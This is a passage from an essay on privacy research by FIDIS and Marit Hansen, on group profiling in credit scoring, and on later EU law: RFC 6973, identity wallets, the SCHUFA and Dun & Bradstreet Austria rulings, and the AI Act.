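Even with a complete log, Petra would not know what the shop did with her data afterwards. Hansen writes that breaches of confidentiality "can hardly be noticed". If the shop sells her data and the buyer sells them again, the Data Track has no entry for the later owners. Third parties may discover some of this, but they may also be wrong. Hansen worries in particular about software that acts on news automatically, because a false rumour could then spread through many systems and be hard to retract.

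The log is itself a risk because it brings together data that Petra had deliberately kept separate. It may also contain other people's data. In *Transparency Tools* (2011), Hedbom, Pulls and Hansen described a log system designed to preserve privacy, which they had developed in PrimeLife, the project that followed PRIME.

Companies may be reluctant to offer transparency because they might have to reorganise their internal processes and because they want to protect trade secrets. Hansen suggests that people who want transparency could be an attractive group of customers. But she also cites a survey in which consumers who wanted more transparency were less willing to let companies profile them. A company that makes its money from profiling therefore has little reason to seek them as customers.

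Hansen's most important concession is that a transparent invasion of privacy is still an invasion. She writes that disclosing less is usually more effective than relying on "notice and choice". Where people have no real choice, they need a supervisory authority, a court or political pressure. German bank customers who had to accept the SCHUFA clause were in this position, and reading the clause did not give them a choice.

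### Trivial data and other people's data

D7.4 contains a more basic objection to tools like the Data Track. According to FIDIS's summary, Hildebrandt considered it a "critical error" to concentrate on protecting data instead of protecting people against knowledge engineering, because profiling can produce intimate knowledge from trivial data. A postcode, a second house move or the use of a parcel locker seems harmless, but combined with thousands of other records, such details may support a prediction about someone's health or solvency.

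Angelos Yannopoulos, a Greek engineer, wrote in one of the replies that people protect obviously sensitive data but are mostly indifferent to what others can construct from trivial data. If he is right, Petra may see nothing worth acting on even in a perfect log.

Hansen has a good answer, at least for Petra's own data. She aims at "user-controlled linkability", meaning that the user discloses little and decides which records others can connect. Trivial records usually become revealing when someone combines them, so it makes sense to control how records are combined as well as who sees the sensitive ones. She titled a 2008 paper "Linkage Control – Integrating the Essence of Privacy Protection into Identity Management Systems".

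Linkage control does not help with other people's data. Petra was never one of the 2,000 borrowers, so she has nothing to withdraw. If 65 of the 240 defaulters had their records deleted, the default rate would fall to 9.04%, just below the bank's limit, and Petra would get her loan for a reason that had nothing to do with her. If reliable borrowers withdrew instead, the rate would rise. Vedder argued in D7.2 that one person's decision to opt out changes the profile for everybody else, so control cannot lie with that person alone. It cannot lie with the group either, because its members mostly share only one characteristic.

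Petra might try to escape the category by disclosing more. With an idemix-style credential, she could prove ten years of punctual payments without revealing whom she had paid, and the bank would then lend to her. But if everyone with such a history did the same, the remaining applicants would be judged by the 15.3% default rate of the other 1,500 borrowers. Reliable payers without such a history, perhaps because they were young or had recently immigrated, would be worse off than before. User control can therefore help some people escape a group profile while making it harsher for those who remain.

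Meints was less worried than Hildebrandt. He wrote in *D7.4* as a private citizen who dealt with these laws in his daily work. He acknowledged that decision-makers turn probabilities into a yes or no without knowing how reliable they are, that a profile may mix up the data of several people, and that some companies deny their data are personal but still use them to make decisions about individuals. But he pointed out that a scoring value is itself personal data, so the law applies to it. He named identity management among the technical remedies and did not fear lasting damage to democracy.

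This is a strong reply to Vedder's claim that privacy rules do not apply. Although the 2,000 records are not about Petra, the score that the bank files under her name is. In D7.3, however, FIDIS found some legal uncertainty about whether data protection law covers group profiling. Even if Petra has a right to see her score and correct errors in it, the 12% is not an error, because it accurately describes the group. A reviewer of *Profiling the European Citizen* also noted a possible gap in the law where profiles come from other people's data.

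Researchers in Hildebrandt's work package wanted tools that would tell people which profiles others might apply to them. One approach in D7.7 was "counterprofiling", in which people combine their own data with outside sources to estimate how an organisation will classify them. Hansen rejected this as the basis for her paper because she found it too narrow and thought the estimate could probably never be accurate, especially if the organisation refused to disclose anything. D7.2 gives her doubts some support, since large organisations can afford profiling technology, while FIDIS found that citizens have few means of profiling them in return.

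Hansen is right about the method, but D7.7 asked for what Petra needs most. The Data Track can show Petra that she gave the bank her address, but not what the bank infers from it unless the bank tells her. Hansen knew this and called for transparency at every stage, including the algorithms. Yet her summary of the right of access in the 1995 directive leaves out the part most relevant to scoring, the right to know the logic behind certain automated decisions.

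The two approaches came closer together in 2008. To prepare D7.12, the work package held a workshop in Brussels that February, where Simone Fischer-Hübner and Hans Hedbom of Karlstad, both co-authors of Hansen's on transparency, spoke about transparency and privacy. FIDIS now used the term "transparency enhancing tools" for legal as well as technical instruments. D7.12 examines how far the two together could let people anticipate the profiles that others apply to them. In D7.9 the network had already considered building legal protection into the technology, and it had named non-discrimination as well as privacy as a value to protect. The two values together fit Petra's complaint better than privacy alone. With a right to know the bank's criteria and software to explain them, she could learn before applying that house moves count against her, but the bank could still refuse the loan.

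## Identity wallets and the law on automated decisions since 2009

When FIDIS ended in 2009, European law had restricted decisions like Petra's refused loan for more than a decade, but most of the identity software that Hansen favoured was still at the prototype stage. Since then, the EU's Court of Justice has widened that restriction. The EU has also ordered every member state to offer people an identity app that does much of what the prototypes did.

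### The terminology in RFC 6973

Pfitzmann, Hansen and Tschofenig (2010) submitted the definitions in July to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's protocols, as *Terminology for Talking about Privacy by Data Minimization*. Pfitzmann died that year, and Hansen kept revising the text with Hannes Tschofenig of Nokia Siemens Networks and others. In March 2012, *Privacy Terminology and Concepts* (Hansen, Tschofenig and colleagues 2012) narrowed the text to personal data in internet protocols. In her publication list, Hansen first appears as a co-author of a companion draft on protocol design in July 2012. A year later that draft became RFC 6973, whose third section is a list of definitions.

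Much of the old vocabulary is still in use. Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, define items of interest, anonymity sets, undetectability and unlinkability in nearly the same way as Pfitzmann and Hansen. In the definition of unlinkability, they replace the vague "sufficiently" with a test of usefulness. The observer must not be able to connect two items with a probability high enough "to be useful to the observer or attacker". That threshold depends on the use, since an advertiser may profit from a guess that is right 60% of the time, while a court would want much more certainty.

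Pfitzmann and Hansen called anyone who worked against the protection an attacker. Cooper and colleagues reserve the word for unauthorised behaviour and call a tacitly authorised party, such as Petra's shop, an observer. They also require that a person adopt a pseudonym with the intent of not revealing other identities, so a number in the phone book no longer counts as one. They leave out the terms "partial identity" and "unobservability".

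RFC 6973 is informational and not an internet standard, so protocol designers may ignore its guidance. Still, a series of drafts and their authors link it to Hansen's work from the FIDIS years, making it the best-documented influence of that work. Pfitzmann and Hansen deserve more of the credit than the network, which had itself borrowed the vocabulary.

### From idemix to the EU identity wallet

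Hansen also continued to work on idemix-type credentials in the EU project ABC4Trust. She co-wrote three chapters of the project's 2015 book, including one on the technology's prospects. In 2014 she and two ULD colleagues, Felix Bieker and Harald Zwingelberg, published a paper on "inspection", the conditional lifting of anonymity that FIDIS had seen as a weakness in idemix.

The EU identity wallet is a phone app that holds a person's official identity data and other attestations, such as a driving licence or a diploma. A 2024 regulation, which revised the EU's rules on electronic identification, requires each member state to provide at least one. Use is voluntary and free for individuals.

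Suppose Petra buys her whisky with such a wallet. The issuing authority has paired each of her attributes with a separate random number and computed a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each pair. It has signed the list of hashes together with a public key whose private counterpart stays in secure hardware. Petra chooses to reveal only "over 18", so the wallet sends the signed list, that attribute and its random number. The shop recomputes the hash, finds it on the list and checks the signature. It cannot test guesses about her name or address because it lacks the random numbers for those entries. The wallet also signs a fresh challenge with the private key, which proves that nobody has merely copied the attestation.

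This gives Petra selective disclosure, but not idemix's unlinkability. The list, the signature and the key are the same at every shop, so two shops can compare them and recognise one customer. To prevent this, the authority can issue a batch of attestations, each with new random numbers and a new key, and the wallet can use each only once. Shops then cannot link her purchases from the attestations alone. An authority that kept copies could still link them if a shop passed on what it had received, which idemix also protects against.

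The regulation is stricter than this basic design. Its technical framework must stop issuers and others from tracking what people do with their attestations, unless the user authorises it, and must enable techniques that ensure unlinkability where a service does not need to identify the user. In June 2024 a group of cryptographers, including Jan Camenisch, a designer of idemix, argued that the Commission's planned architecture did not meet these requirements and recommended anonymous credentials instead. Hardware is part of the difficulty, because the security chips in ordinary phones support conventional signatures but not the newer kind that anonymous credentials need.

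The wallet also has a close counterpart to the Data Track, PRIME's log of disclosures. Under the regulation, users must be able to see which services they have dealt with and what data they exchanged, ask a service to erase data, and report a suspicious request to the data protection authority. Hansen had already described very similar functions in her paper on transparency tools, though the regulation does not cite PRIME or FIDIS. As Hansen admitted in 2008, such a log does not show how the shop itself processes the data.

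The regulation describes the wallet as under the user's "sole control", which is only partly accurate. Petra decides what to show, and a service may not refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires identification. Services must also register and state what data they intend to request. But the state provides or recognises the wallet, an accredited body certifies it, and the provider can revoke it if its security fails. Apple or Google usually controls the operating system it runs on. In D3.1's terms, the wallet combines a user-controlled tool with a government's account management.

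Member states have until 24 December 2026 to provide their wallets. The German government planned to launch its wallet in January 2027. Banks and other private services legally required to use strong authentication for customers have until December 2027 to accept the wallets. FIDIS had classed user-controlled tools as experimental partly because they depended on public money. The EU has now made supply and acceptance compulsory, but in early December 2026 it is too soon to judge how many people will want to use the wallets.

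### The rule of 1995

To get her loan, Petra would have needed the law on automated decisions rather than a wallet. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive already gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things such as their creditworthiness. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, with safeguards such as a chance for people to put their point of view. Article 12 gave people a right to know the logic involved in automated processing, at least for the decisions covered by Article 15.

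Credit bureaus could argue that the bank made the decision and they only supplied a number, and that their method was a trade secret. In January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely accepted both arguments. It held that the credit bureau SCHUFA had to disclose which data it had used about a woman, but not how it weighted the data or which groups it compared her with. It also held that a score was not an automated decision if a person at the bank still made the final decision.

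The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and kept its basic structure. Article 22 again covers decisions based "solely on automated processing" and adds the words "including profiling". It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences.

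### SCHUFA: the score as a decision

The dispute that defeated the first defence began when a bank refused a man a loan on the basis of his SCHUFA score. He asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and demanded that it erase data. SCHUFA told him the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against the company, so the man sued the commissioner, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU).

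The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that "decision" has a broad meaning and can include calculating a probability. Calculating the man's score was automated profiling, and it significantly affected him because, according to the Wiesbaden court, an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score is therefore itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, a phrase the law firm Arthur Cox quotes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

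The Court reasoned mainly from the gap that the opposite reading would leave when two companies divide the work. If only the bank decided, a customer could ask only the bank for the logic, which the bank generally does not have. SCHUFA has the logic but would not have to explain it.

According to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), scoring remains permitted under certain conditions. The bureau must qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22. Germany's data protection act had a provision on scoring, but the Court seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law and left the question to the court in Wiesbaden.

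It is less clear how much weight a bank may give a score before the rule applies. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, noted that the judgment does not settle when a score stops being decisive or how a company could prove it. Suppose a bank used to refuse 99 of 100 applicants below a threshold, and now has a clerk who approves ten of them after looking at their payslips. The clerk has some influence, but the score may still decide the outcome for the other 90.

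In a press release on the day of the judgment, *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, called the ruling ground-breaking for AI-based decisions as well as credit scoring. It could also apply to software that ranks job applicants, if the employer rarely departs from the ranking.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

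The CJEU considered trade secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute that began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

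CK then tried to enforce the judgment. The city of Vienna refused, saying that the company had already done enough, although it had added nothing since losing. CK went to court again, and a court-appointed expert listed what she would need: the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check the answer, the expert also wanted other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, points out that CK's score was good, which gave reason for suspicion.

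On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company might say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

This could be quite useful to Petra. Suppose the default rate was 7% among borrowers in her postcode who had moved only once in three years. The bank could tell her that it would have lent to her if she had moved one time fewer. She could not undo the move, but she would know that her record of punctual payments had not counted, and could cite that record when contesting the decision.

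The Court held that a company invoking a trade secret or other people's privacy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. Austria could not keep a rule that normally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake. CK might never see other customers' scores, but someone independent of the company could compare hers with them.

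### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) adds a right to an explanation of decisions that have significant adverse effects and are made using a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. Whoever uses the system must explain its role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so the right can still apply when a clerk signs off on the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already give such a right, and a bank that just looks up default rates in a table may not be using an AI system.

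The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would loosen the older rule by turning Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which companies may decide automatically. A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Petra would lose one of her better arguments, that a bank which could employ a loan officer does not need to leave the decision to a machine. The safeguards, including the right to contest, would remain. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change. A companion proposal would delay the AI Act's high-risk rules, with those for credit scoring applying from December 2027 at the latest.

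### What FIDIS foresaw and what it left open

FIDIS was right about unequal knowledge. The loyalty programmes in ULD's study had cited trade secrecy, as Dun & Bradstreet did years later. Meints had also reported critics' argument that credit scoring itself broke the rule on automated decisions, though he did not predict that it would succeed. The CJEU adopted a similar argument 18 years after D7.2.

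The 1995 directive had already recognised the need to see the logic behind automated decisions, so this is harder to count as foresight. The network contributed by asking how people could use such a right. With counterprofiling, people would have had to work out for themselves how a company would classify them. The Court suggested that the company do the calculation instead, which also addresses Hansen's doubts about accuracy.

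The law has changed least on harm from group profiles. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to assess or predict something about an individual, such as reliability or economic situation. This covers the bank's use of the 12% default rate to assess Petra, but it is less clear that it covers the earlier step of deriving that rate from other people's records. Both rulings help people understand and contest a score, but they don't forbid a bank to judge a reliable customer by an accurate average. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a simpler score based on twelve published criteria, including how long a person has lived at their current address. Moving house would still count against a customer like Petra, though she could now see that it does.

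The AI Act comes closer to meeting Hildebrandt's demand for protection against the knowledge that profiling produces. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, whether or not those data include the person later affected.

Influence is much harder to show than foresight. The clearest trace is at the Council of Europe, whose experts cited D7.2 in a study for the committee that later drafted a 2010 recommendation on profiling. The recommendation defines a profile as "a set of data characterising a category of individuals" that is meant to be applied to an individual, which is close to FIDIS's group profile. It is not binding, and the GDPR's definition differs. Any influence on the two CJEU rulings would be difficult to detect, because the court's judgments rest on legislation and earlier cases and rarely cite research.

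### Hansen as commissioner

Hansen succeeded Thilo Weichert as data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, and so as head of ULD, in 2015. ULD published her speech at the handover on 3 September as *Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo Weichert und Amtsantritt von Marit Hansen* (2015). The CDU, SPD, Greens, FDP and SSW, which included both government and opposition parties, jointly nominated her for a further term in the parliamentary paper *Wahl der Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz* (2020).

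Hansen had no supervisory role in either court case, because Hesse's commissioner supervises SCHUFA and the Austrian authority supervises Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But in 2023 she chaired the conference of Germany's data protection authorities. Its announcement of 9 May, *Konferenz der unabhängigen Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden tagt zum 105. Mal* (2023), listed scoring on the agenda for its meeting in Rendsburg, along with automated data analysis by police and intelligence services.

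In August 2023, Hansen told a summer school in Oslo that under the GDPR people could complain to a data protection authority free of charge and, if necessary, take the authority itself to court (*AI and Data Protection*, Hansen 2023). The claimant in the SCHUFA case had done both, and the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg agreed with him four months later. In 2008 Hansen had wanted software to prepare such complaints, and as commissioner she later headed an office that received them.

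ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026* (2026), which covers 2025, still lists Hansen as commissioner. Her tenure is now at or near its end. On 30 September 2026, the broadcaster n-tv reported that Ambrock was soon to take over as state commissioner (*Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden*, 2026).
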